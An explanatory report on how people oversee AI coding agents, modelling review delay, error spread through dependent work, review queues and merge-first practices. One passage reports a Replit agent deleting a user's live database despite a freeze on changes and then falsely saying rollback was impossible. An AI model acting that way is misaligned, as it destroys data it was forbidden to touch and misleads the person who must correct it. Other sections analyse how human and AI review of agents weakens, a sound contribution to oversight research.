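# Review Delay, Dependent Work and the Limits of Safe AI Agent Autonomy

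## Checking an AI agent's work after the fact

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools that change files, databases or services. A programmer might ask one to add a feature to a website. The agent reads the existing code, writes new code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again until the feature works or the agent gives up. Programming is the most common use so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of about a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models.

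People can supervise an AI agent by approving each action before it happens, or by letting the agent act and checking the results later, assuming they can still undo mistakes. Checking later is now common, but people disagree about its safety, specifically about whether it works only if people catch errors faster than other work comes to depend on them.

### Why people stop approving each action

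Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires its user's approval for every action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but do so differently.

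Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are less hopeful in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users facing repeated requests stop reading what they approve, and they argue that agents produce steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Their position paper draws on other people's experiments, but Anthropic's data fit part of their argument. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be present, so it isn't an option for work that runs overnight.

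### From the agent's sandbox to the shared code

Programmers had a routine for checking one another's work long before AI agents existed, and they now use it to check agents' work too. As a hypothetical example, a retailer with customers in the United States and Canada asks an agent for a program that adds up what each customer has spent this year, in US dollars. Each payment record has an amount and, in a separate field, a currency code. The agent thinks the code shows where the customer lives, so it treats every amount as US dollars. If a Canadian dollar is worth 0.70 US dollars, a customer who paid 10,000 Canadian dollars has spent 7,000 US dollars, but the program records 10,000.

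The agent writes this program in a sandbox, a computing environment from which its commands cannot reach the retailer's live systems. There it edits a branch, a separate line of the code's history that leaves the shared version unchanged. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how several agents working at once can each have their own worktree, a separate working folder for the same project. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide for developers who use agents, recommends running all the tests before the agent starts, so that its faults can be told apart from older ones, and saving a snapshot after each step that passes the tests.

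When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes kept separate from the shared code until a person or an automated system accepts it. The retailer's automated tests then run the program on ten sample payments and compare its total with the correct one. All ten payments happen to be in US dollars, so the program passes.

Some companies add an automated reviewer at this point. At Anthropic, a Claude model checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the shared code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a retrospective analysis found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a useful result for a check that takes little human time, but about two thirds of those bugs would still have gone through.

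Merging a proposed change means accepting it into the shared code, after which others can build on it. The retailer automatically merges any change whose tests pass, and its release system deploys the new program immediately. A person will read the change later in the week. If that reader objects, one command can revert it by adding another change that cancels the first.

### Rollback, compensation and fix forward

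Reverting code is only one way to deal with a mistake, and engineers distinguish three.

Rollback returns a system to the state it had before an action. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a Replit user, Jason Lemkin, at a time when he had forbidden any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. Branches and tests protect only the shared code, and this deletion never went through a pull request because the agent had direct access to the database.

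Compensation is a new action taken to offset an earlier one that cannot be erased. For example, if a shop charges a card twice, it can refund one of the charges, but both that charge and the refund stay on the customer's statement.

Fixing forward means repairing an error with a further change instead of removing the original one. For example, if a new checkout page works except for a button that fails on one brand of phone, an engineer corrects the button and leaves the page up.

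### The timeline of an error

The retailer's program goes live on Monday at 10:00. On Tuesday morning the weekly sales report uses its totals and shows Canadian sales about 43% too high. That afternoon another team connects its discount service to the same totals, so that anyone who has spent more than 9,000 dollars gets 5% off. On Wednesday the marketing system emails the customers who qualify. The customer who spent 7,000 US dollars reads that they have spent 10,000 and earned a discount.

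| Time | Event | Stage of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:40 | The agent writes the faulty line in its branch | Introduced |
| Monday 10:00 | The retailer's rule merges the change and the program goes live | Open to reliance |
| Tuesday 06:00 | The sales report draws on the totals | Relied on |
| Tuesday 15:00 | The discount service starts to use the totals | Relied on |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Customers receive the email | Relied on |
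| Thursday 10:00 | A reviewer finishes reading the change and sees that it converts no currencies | Noticed |
| Thursday 16:00 | Engineers have traced where the wrong totals went | Diagnosed |
| Friday 10:00 | A corrected program replaces the faulty one and recalculates the totals | Removed |

The report, the discount service and the email are dependent work, meaning later code, data, decisions or actions that assume the agent's output is correct. If a manager reads the report on Tuesday and orders more stock for Canada, that order is also dependent work, even though no computer system links it to the faulty line.

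Two intervals matter in this timeline, and both start at 10:00 on Monday, when others can first rely on the change. Review latency is the time from that moment until a review of the change is finished, here 72 hours. Exposure time runs from the same moment until someone has removed or repaired the faulty change, here 96 hours. The 20 minutes between the writing of the line and the merge belong to neither interval, because nobody else could use the program yet. When the review is what finds the error, the two are related by a simple sum:

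exposure time = review latency + time to diagnose + time to repair

96 hours = 72 + 6 + 18

If a reviewer reads the change on Thursday and misses the error, the review latency is still 72 hours, but the exposure time continues until something else reveals the mistake, perhaps a question from a Canadian customer three weeks later. Quick review therefore shortens exposure only when reviewers catch the error.

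The repair in this case uses all three methods. Engineers roll back the discount service to its previous version while they work, then fix forward by adding the missing conversion to the agent's program. The company compensates customers who received the wrong email with an apology and a voucher because, as Vanlightly observes of a misdirected email, nobody can unread it. The email is an external effect, a consequence outside the systems the operator can restore. Exposure time as defined here ends on Friday, when engineers install the corrected program, even if customers still believe what the email said. An undo can also fail inside the company's own systems, because later changes often depend on earlier ones.

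### Approval before the merge and review after it

If the retailer had required a person's approval before the merge, and the same reviewer had taken the same three days, the reviewer would have seen the missing conversion on Thursday. The agent would have corrected it in its branch, and the wrong totals would have reached no one. The review latency would have been zero, since it counts only time during which others can rely on the change. But the sales report and the discount service would have had to wait until the end of the week for yearly totals, as would any other work that needed them.

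If the reviewer misses an error before approving the merge, exposure begins at the merge, just as it would have without approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. A reviewer who assumed this would have missed the currency error, because the tests used ten sample payments in US dollars.

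### How long agents work unattended and how much they write

How much this choice matters depends on how much work agents do between checks. Anthropic measures the length of turns, where a turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, stops with a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures come from interactive sessions and stop in early 2026, so they probably understate what agents do now. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and systems that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

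Those few days are measured in human working time, as are the most quoted figures on agent autonomy. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it evaluates. The 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes an expert 16 hours may take an agent only a few. METR's set of tasks can reliably measure time horizons only up to about 16 hours, a limit that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached in the spring of 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*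 that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Agents score lower on companies' own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The kind of failure matters as much for oversight as the rate. An agent that stops with an error message alerts its user to the problem, whereas the retailer's agent delivered a program that ran, passed its tests and gave plausible totals.

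Agents now write most of the new code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve all of it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). No one has measured the share for the whole software industry. In a survey that EconoTimes also cites, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

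In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have more lines to check. If the hours available for human review had stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

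Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but it counted each action separately. The retailer's agent only edited files in a branch and opened a pull request, both of which could be reversed. Two days later, a different system sent the email, using the agent's totals as it would have used any others.

There are three positions on what to do about this. The first is to limit the agent, with shorter runs between checks, access to fewer systems or fewer merges per day, so that review can keep ahead of dependent work. The second is to merge first and then focus on finding and repairing errors quickly. The third is to let the agent continue at full speed but require a waiting period before anyone else may build on its work.

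## The case for a limit: review must outpace dependence

The case for limiting agents starts from the fact that people write code slowly. Zechner (2026), a programmer who created the agent framework Pi, argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* that this slowness used to protect software because it limited how many mistakes one person could add in a day. An agent can write 20,000 lines in a few hours. Suppose people and agents both make one mistake per 1,000 lines. The agent would add 20 mistakes in an afternoon, while a person who writes 200 lines a day would need 100 working days to add as many.

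The share of faulty lines is the same in both cases, so the agent's speed doesn't by itself make the software worse. Zechner argues that the difference is whether people fix early mistakes before adding more. A person who works in the same code for five months keeps running into their own early mistakes and fixes them once they become painful enough. Someone who directs a group of agents without reading their code discovers the mistakes only when a new feature won't fit the existing design, or when a release deletes users' data.

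Zechner thinks the code is no longer easy to repair by then. The agents wrote the tests as well, so nobody can trust those either. An agent that tries to clean up must first find all the code that needs changing, and it misses more of that code as the codebase grows. He says large companies take years to produce software this tangled, but two people with agents can do it within weeks.

Zechner calls his evidence anecdotal, but some measurements support it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent running on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% once an edit had failed. GPT-4 is an old model, and edits that fail once may just be harder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 152 reported incidents and counts 38 in which an agent carried an error into later actions without the user seeing it. In one incident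 outside programming, the news app NewsBreak published an AI-generated story about a Christmas Day murder that never happened, and the local police had to deny it publicly. Such incidents can show that errors spread before anyone notices, but not how often, because people don't report the errors they catch in time.

Willison (2026), another programmer who writes about agents, agrees with Zechner about the problem and adds that changes a team would once have considered over weeks now arrive in hours. Zechner wants people to write the most important parts by hand and to limit each day's generated code to what they can review, but Willison doubts that writing by hand is the best solution.

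### How fast an error spreads

Zechner gives no formula. The model below is original to this report and uses invented values to illustrate how quickly people would have to remove an error if he is right about compounding.

Start with one faulty piece of work. Suppose that each affected piece gains b new dependents per day, and that every dependent is itself affected and gains dependents at the same rate. With n affected pieces, the total then grows by b × n per day. This is how compound interest works, and it gives

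affected set after t days = e^(bt)

where e is about 2.718 and the affected set includes the original piece. To keep the set below N pieces, people have to remove the error while bt is still below ln(N), the natural logarithm of N:

exposure time < ln(N) / b

If the limit is 10 affected pieces, ln(N) is about 2.3. When each affected piece gains one dependent every two days on average (b = 0.5), people have 4.6 days to remove the error. If agents triple that pace (b = 1.5), people have 1.5 days. Raising the limit tenfold, to 100 pieces, only doubles these times.

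When engineers removed the retailer's currency error after four days, it had affected five pieces of work: the program, the sales report, the order for more stock, the discount service and the email. That corresponds to a b of about 0.4 per day. At the same rate, another four days would have brought the total to 25.

### Errors found at random times

Nobody knows in advance when an error will be found. The simplest assumption is that people find each hidden error at a constant rate d per day, however old it is, so an error stays hidden for 1/d days on average. We also assume for now that people remove an error as soon as they find it.

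Suppose a company merges 1,000 errors on the same day and b is 0.5. If d is 0.6, only two or three errors are still hidden ten days later. Each affects 148 pieces, and together they affect about 370. If d is 0.4, 18 errors are still hidden, and together they affect about 2,700 pieces. The company has found 98% of its errors in the second case, yet the hidden damage is larger than on the first day and still growing.

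The average size of the affected set at the moment of removal follows from the same two rates. The chance that an error is still hidden after t days is e^(-dt), and people find it in the next instant at rate d, when it affects e^(bt) pieces. Adding up over all possible times of discovery gives

average affected set = ∫ d · e^(-dt) · e^(bt) dt = d / (d - b), if d is greater than b

With b = 0.5, the average is 2 pieces at a detection rate of 1 and 6 pieces at a detection rate of 0.6. At 0.5 or below, the average has no finite value, so people must catch errors faster than others build on them to keep it finite.

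Close to the threshold, the average number of pieces an error affects is a poor guide to a typical error. At d = 0.6, half of all errors affect fewer than two pieces by the time someone removes them, while about 6% affect more than ten. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains why with a mechanism that Reed and Hughes proposed, in which groups grow exponentially and die out at random times. Their final sizes follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous cases can make up much of the total. When such a distribution has no finite average, the average of one sample is almost useless for predicting the average of the next. A company past the threshold could have months of small incidents and learn very little about how large the next one will be.

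Repair time adds to the problem because others keep building on the faulty work while engineers trace and correct it. The retailer's engineers took a day to do this. At b = 0.5, one extra day multiplies the average by about 1.65, so an average of 2 becomes 3.3.

A similar result holds within a single agent's run, where each step builds on earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run in which the agent can fall into a contaminated state. In this model, the agent's chance of getting through a long run depends mainly on how quickly it detects the problem and recovers. These parameters are also illustrative, so the two models support the same reasoning but provide no measurements.

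### When undoing costs more than the error

The ability to undo an agent's work gives people control only if they would use it. Suppose that checking and repairing each affected piece of work takes one hour, and that living with the error would add 40 hours of work in total. With b = 0.5, the affected set reaches 40 pieces after 7.4 days. After that, removing the error takes more work than leaving it in place. The company still has the right to roll back, but that right no longer gives it any control, because no sensible manager would use it.

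SE-ML describes this happening within a single agent session. An agent renames a function, updates the 12 places that call it, adjusts the tests and rewrites the documentation. Then someone finds a bug. If the developer goes back to the point just after the renaming, all 12 callers still use the old name, so the program doesn't work. Unless the agent saved consistent states along the way, the developer may have to return to the start of the session. According to SE-ML, recovery can take so much effort that teams put up with the bad state or throw away good work along with it.

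This argument holds only if the work of removing an error grows faster than the harm of leaving it in place. That is plausible for the flaws that worry Zechner most, such as duplicated code or a clumsy design, which do a fairly constant amount of harm but can't be removed without changing everything built around them. The retailer's wrong totals, however, do further harm with every new report and discount that uses them. The reasons to correct them therefore grow along with the work involved, so a company is less likely to tolerate them than a clumsy design.

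### The review queue

The detection rate, treated as fixed so far, depends on how busy the reviewers are. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes the past success of code review to "a happy accident of relative speed". Experienced engineers could review code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it, so review kept up. Agents write code faster than anyone can read it.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows what happens as the work approaches what reviewers can handle. Suppose that the retailer merges agents' changes immediately and that one reviewer then reads them in order. Changes arrive at random, r per day on average. The reviewer can get through m per day on average, with some changes taking longer than others. In the simplest version of this model, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

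average time = 1 / (m - r)

If reviewers can handle 20 changes per day and 10 arrive, changes take an average of 0.1 day to get through review, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour working day. At 18 arrivals per day the average is half a day, and at 19.5 it is two days. Going from 18 to 19.5 adds only 8% more changes but makes the average four times as long, because random arrivals come in bunches and a reviewer who is busy nearly all the time has few quiet periods to catch up.

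The queue also fits into the growth model, because the time until a review is finished follows the same random pattern as the discovery of errors above, at a rate of m - r. If the reviewer catches every error and someone fixes it immediately, the detection rate equals the spare review capacity.

| Changes merged per day (r) | Spare capacity (m - r) | Average time until reviewed | Average affected set at b = 0.5 |
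|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 day | 1.05 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.5 day | 1.33 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 day | 2 |
| 19.5 | 0.5 | 2 days | No finite value |
| 20 or more | None | Keeps growing | No finite value |

The reviewer in this example loses control at 19.5 changes per day, before the queue becomes unstable. Up to that point the table understates the problem because it holds b constant. If agents merge more changes into the same code, each existing piece probably gains dependents faster as well. Suppose that merges rise from 10 to 19 per day and b rises in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.95. The average affected set then grows from 1.05 pieces to 20, a nineteenfold increase in the damage per error, because dependence and delay have both increased.

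This argument assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the errors that get past review are later discovered at a rate below b, the average size of the affected set is infinite, no matter how quickly the reviewer works.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models missed errors as extra work that returns to the same people. In one example, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand. With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15% of the outputs come back later for repairs that average over two hours. The AI route still takes less human time, averaging 0.85 hours per task. But tasks wait longer with AI whenever the team would have been less than about 76% busy doing the work by hand, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. Above that load, the time saved matters more, and AI shortens the wait. The effect of more AI output on the queue therefore depends on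 how much human attention each output needs in total, including later repairs.

### What reviewers do when they fall behind

Real reviewers seldom let a queue grow forever. They can also check less. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate when this is rational for a reviewer who can guess how likely each output is to contain an error. The reviewer should check an output only if that probability exceeds

cost of the reviewer's time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

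When the queue is longer, each minute spent reviewing one output delays more of the others, so an output must be more likely to be wrong before it gets a review. In the simulation, making risky outputs more common raises this threshold from about 11% to 33%, even though the reviewer is neither tired nor careless. The reviewer would check an output with a one-in-four chance of being wrong at the lower threshold but skip it at the higher one.

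The best data from inside a company are in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size.

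Reviewers at this company read changes before they were merged, so the longer reviews delayed new work but didn't leave faulty code in the shared code for longer. The thinner reviews are more worrying, because any errors they missed went straight into the shared code. But the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. The same results would also be expected if people had stopped looking for errors, or if removing them had become too much work.

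Individual reviewers change their habits too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while the time to complete a review rose about 3.5-fold. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell. Some of the extra approvals may reflect trust that the agents had earned. But the longer review times and fewer comments suggest that the pull requests spent the extra time waiting in a queue rather than being read carefully.

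Open-source projects, where anyone can submit a change, can build up large review backlogs. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) reported in February that OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. After waiting long enough, many changes no longer fit the current code and can't be merged. Ronacher expects people to remain the bottleneck as long as they are accountable for what they release, since they can't answer for code they don't understand.

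### Is review capacity really fixed?

The argument for a limit usually assumes that human review capacity stays fixed while agent output grows. Companies can hire more reviewers, as the company that He and colleagues studied in effect did, but people take longer to learn an unfamiliar codebase than agents take to start work. Capacity may even shrink. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who rely on automated systems gradually lose the skills and attention they need to supervise them. In the queue above, with arrivals steady at 18 changes per day, a drop in review capacity from 20 to 19 changes per day would double the average delay.

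Reviewers' work also grows less than agents' output, since people discard much of what agents write. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of agent use in which only 44% of agent-produced code was included in commits, the saved changes that form a project's history. Deciding what to discard also takes attention, though often less than a full review.

The larger objection is that people are no longer the only reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Osmani reports that Anthropic's AI reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests receiving a substantive review from 16% to 54%. On his own projects, Osmani lets agents sort incoming changes by risk, then spends his time on the dangerous ones. If AI reviewers catch the same errors that people would, m grows with r and the queue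 doesn't have to fill up.

Whether they do depends on how independent they are of the agents that wrote the code. Osmani warns that models from the same family tend to miss the same errors, and *Beyond Code Generation* asks what independent evidence remains when one model approves another's work. It recommends matching the depth of review to the risk rather than having people read everything, which would hold agents to the speed of human reading. The claim that capacity is fixed therefore holds for human attention but not for review as a whole, and the case for a limit is strongest where only a person would notice the error. A model can confirm that the retailer's program adds up the amounts it receives, but someone has to know that the company also sells in Canadian dollars. A model with that information could check this too.

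### Where the growth model is too simple

Real systems are finite, so an error can affect only a limited number of pieces. If growth stops once everything within reach is affected, the average is always finite and changes gradually around d = b, with no sharp threshold. The next table again uses b = 0.5.

| Detection rate (d) | Average if at most 100 pieces can be affected | Average if at most 10,000 can be affected | Average with no maximum |
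|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 10 | No finite value |
| 0.4 | 8.6 | 28 | No finite value |
| 0.25 | 19 | 199 | No finite value |

In a small system, then, a team that falls slightly below the threshold will hardly notice. The same shortfall does much more damage in a large system, where an error can keep spreading for longer before there is nothing left for it to affect.

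The model also gives every piece the same dependence rate, but most pieces of software have few dependents or none. In *Complex Dependencies in Large Software Systems*, Kohring (2009) counted dependents in Debian, a collection of over 22,000 software packages built around Linux, and in Maven, a set of repositories for Java software. In both, the counts followed Zipf's law, which here means that for every package with more than 100 dependents, roughly ten have more than 10.

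This unevenness does not change the average damage, but it concentrates the damage in fewer errors. Suppose nine pieces in ten never gain a dependent and the tenth, a busy piece, gains five per day, so the average b is still 0.5. With d = 1, the average affected set is still 2, but an error in a busy piece affects 11 pieces on average, while any other error affects only its own piece. Most errors would therefore do no lasting harm even if nobody reviewed them for weeks. This weakens the case for slowing down everything an agent does but strengthens the case for checking busy pieces quickly, provided people can tell in advance which pieces will be busy.

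The most important assumption is that dependents gain dependents of their own. If new work attaches only to the original piece, the number of dependents grows linearly, reaching bt after t days. At b = 0.5, the affected set then takes 18 days instead of 4.6 to reach ten pieces. With random detection, the average number of dependents is b/d, which is finite however slowly people find errors. Slower review still lets more dependents build up, but there is no threshold at which people lose control.

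The evidence on this is indirect. Maillart, Sornette and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Tests of Zipf's law Mechanism In Open Source Linux Distribution*, compared successive versions of Debian and found that packages gain dependents roughly in proportion to the number they already have, with a great deal of random variation. The exponential model also assumes growth in proportion to size. But they counted only direct dependents, so their result doesn't show that errors travel down long chains. Kohring argues, more relevantly, that the number of direct dependents is a poor guide to a package's importance, because a package with few of them can matter a great deal if those few are themselves important. Even where such chains exist, a dependent doesn't always inherit the fault. For example, a report that used the retailer's program only to count customers would still have been correct.

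Finally, the model keeps d constant as dependents accumulate, although wider use may also expose an error sooner. How quickly errors surface varies with the kind of work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), calls software something of an exception, because programs can check its outputs and its errors surface quickly. According to the report, legal work needs a qualified person to check it, and long-term planning has no correct answer to compare a plan with, so early errors compound over every later step. If the report is right, most of the evidence on reviewing agents comes from software, where falling behind on review does the least damage.

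## The case for merging first and correcting later

If errors in software surface quickly, a team may do better to merge an agent's work immediately and repair whatever breaks. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built an internal application this way. The team grew from three engineers to seven, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote all the code, including the tests and release scripts. After five months the project had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests, or roughly 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Single Codex runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

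Human review of pull requests is optional, and few checks can block a merge. When a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says that most human review now happens after the merge. He reads a sample of the code to learn where the agents struggle, much as the technical head of a 500-person organisation would.

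The pace has since increased about three- or fourfold. Lopopolo told Latent Space that it reached 5 to 10 pull requests per engineer per day in January, and Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) gives a later figure of 70 per week. Tessl's starting figure of 3.5 per week would make the increase twentyfold, but 1,500 pull requests from three engineers in five months is more than three per day, even counting weekends.

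Lopopolo's reason for merging so freely is that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with low output. A simple comparison shows why both statements can be true. Merging first costs less when

chance that review would catch an error × extra cost of fixing it after the merge < cost of waiting for review

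Suppose that review would catch an error in 5% of changes, and that fixing one after the merge takes an extra 10 hours. Merging first then adds an average of half an hour of work per change. If the team would lose an hour waiting for a reviewer, it should merge first. If a reviewer is free and answers within minutes, it should wait. It should also wait if a late fix takes an extra 200 hours, because merging first then adds an average of 10 hours per change.

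Faster agents lengthen the queue for review, but they also build more work on each error before anyone corrects it. In Lopopolo's clearest example of an easy correction, no other work depends on the error because the code hasn't been merged. When an engineer rejects a pull request, Symphony, the team's system for running many agents, deletes the whole attempt and starts again. Nobody minds, since no person spent time writing it. Removing a change after the merge may take much more work.

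### Checks that run without people

As output grew, the OpenAI team ran short of human time to test the application, so it gave more of the checking to agents. Codex first reviews its own change, then asks other agents to review it, answers their comments and repeats this until every reviewer is satisfied. At first the loop didn't always end, because the author agent accepted every comment and the reviewers then made new comments on each revision. The team then told the reviewers to favour merging and leave out minor points, and allowed the author agent to reject or postpone comments.

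Each change gets its own running copy of the application, with separate logs and performance measurements. Codex can open this copy, click through it and look at screenshots. It can reproduce a reported bug, record a video of the failure, write a fix, record a second video of the repaired version and merge the change. It asks a person only when a decision requires judgement.

Other automated checks restrict which parts of the code may depend on which. Within each business area, the code has six layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and dependencies may run in only one direction. Functions that several areas share, such as login, enter through a single interface. The checks reject any change that breaks these rules, with an error message that includes repair instructions for the agent. In the growth model, these rules lower the dependence rate because they leave fewer dependencies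 through which errors can spread. Faults can still spread from the data types to every layer above them, but not from the user interface to the layers below.

In *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo, Böckeler (2026) objects that all these measures protect the internal quality of the code, and that Lopopolo leaves out how the team verifies what the product does. She also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software. Her first objection goes slightly too far, since Codex does operate the application and test its own fixes, but it tests them against its own understanding of the task. The retailer's agent, for example, could have run its program in a separate copy, seen it add up every payment and concluded that it worked.

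### Cleaning up before bad patterns spread

Codex copies the patterns it finds in existing code, including the poor ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the poor code, but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote "golden principles" into the project. One principle requires agents to check the format of incoming data, so that they don't write code based on a guess. Background agents now scan the code regularly for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. Most of these requests take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. According to Tessl, a person approves or rejects the proposals, and the agents use these decisions in the next scan.

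Lopopolo compares accumulated flaws to a high-interest loan. He says the new process catches bad patterns every day, before they can spread for days or weeks. He thereby accepts part of Zechner's argument for limiting agents, because there would be no reason to hurry if corrections always stayed easy. If bad patterns spread at b = 0.5, one instance becomes 33 after a week and about 1,100 after two weeks. Lopopolo's team responds by looking for copies more often, rather than slowing the copying as Zechner would.

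The scans can find only what someone has written a rule against, so the team keeps adding rules. If a network request without a time limit sets off an alert, Lopopolo asks Codex to fix the request and to update the documentation to require a limit on every request, which can prevent many similar failures. But a Latent Space interviewer pointed out that whoever writes such a rule may overlook an exception, and the rule will still apply everywhere. A mistaken rule affects every later change that follows it, so a few minutes of human review are probably worth more when spent on a rule than almost anywhere else in the code.

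### How much agent reviewers catch

Lopopolo gives no figures for how many errors the reviewing agents catch or how often they object to sound code. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had already got past the company's other checks, so the reviewer may catch a larger share of ordinary errors.

A reviewer can also raise more false alarms than it catches errors. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain an error and that a reviewer catches a third of these, or about 17. If it also objects to 5% of the 950 sound changes, it raises about 48 false alarms, so about three in four of its alarms are false. An author agent that acts on every alarm will keep altering code that was already correct. The OpenAI team's instruction to lean towards merging should reduce this problem, but a reviewer that objects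 less often will probably also miss more errors.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Three reviewers that each catch a third of all errors would together catch 70% if their misses were unrelated. If all three miss the same errors, they still catch only a third, and approval from all three is no better than approval from one. Osmani warns that models from the same family tend to miss the same errors, so three agents built on one model would probably catch somewhere between a third and 70%.

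Using a different model as reviewer wouldn't remove every shared blind spot, because some come from missing information. Lopopolo's team stores its knowledge in project documents and points the authoring and reviewing agents at the same ones. He says that anything Codex cannot reach while it works, such as a decision in a chat thread, effectively doesn't exist for it. The author, the reviewer and the agent that writes the tests can all miss a fact that isn't in those documents, such as the retailer's Canadian sales, whichever models they run on.

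### Errors that come to light through use

The growth model kept the detection rate constant, but wider use makes many software errors easier to find. If a checkout button is broken, more customers will run into the problem as more pages use the button.

Suppose that each affected piece of work has a chance a per day of exposing the error. With n affected pieces, people discover the error at a rate of a × n per day, while new dependents appear at a rate of b × n. Both rates grow with n, so their ratio stays the same. At any size, the chance that the next event is a new dependent rather than the discovery is b / (a + b). On average, b/a new dependents appear before the discovery, which gives

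average affected set at discovery = 1 + b / a

The average is finite for any a above zero. With b = 0.5 and a = 0.1, it is 6 pieces, whereas a constant detection rate of 0.1 would give no finite average. The chance that an error affects more than 30 pieces before anyone finds it is only (5/6)^30, or about 0.4%.

| Chance per day that an affected piece exposes the error (a) | Average affected set at b = 0.5 | Average affected set at b = 1.5 |
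|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 151 |
| 0.001 | 501 | 1,501 |
| 0 | No finite value | No finite value |

Tripling the dependence rate at most triples the damage, but there is no longer a threshold at which people lose control. If people also use the software three times as much, so that a triples too, the average damage doesn't change. This is a serious answer to the case for a limit, and it applies to failures that set off an alert and page an engineer.

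Merging first and correcting later doesn't suit errors that normal use never exposes. For example, an agent might build a page where customers can see their past orders but forget to check that each order belongs to the person asking for it. Ordinary customers see the right orders, so the page appears to work however many people use it. The first person to notice may be an attacker, who has good reason not to report the flaw.

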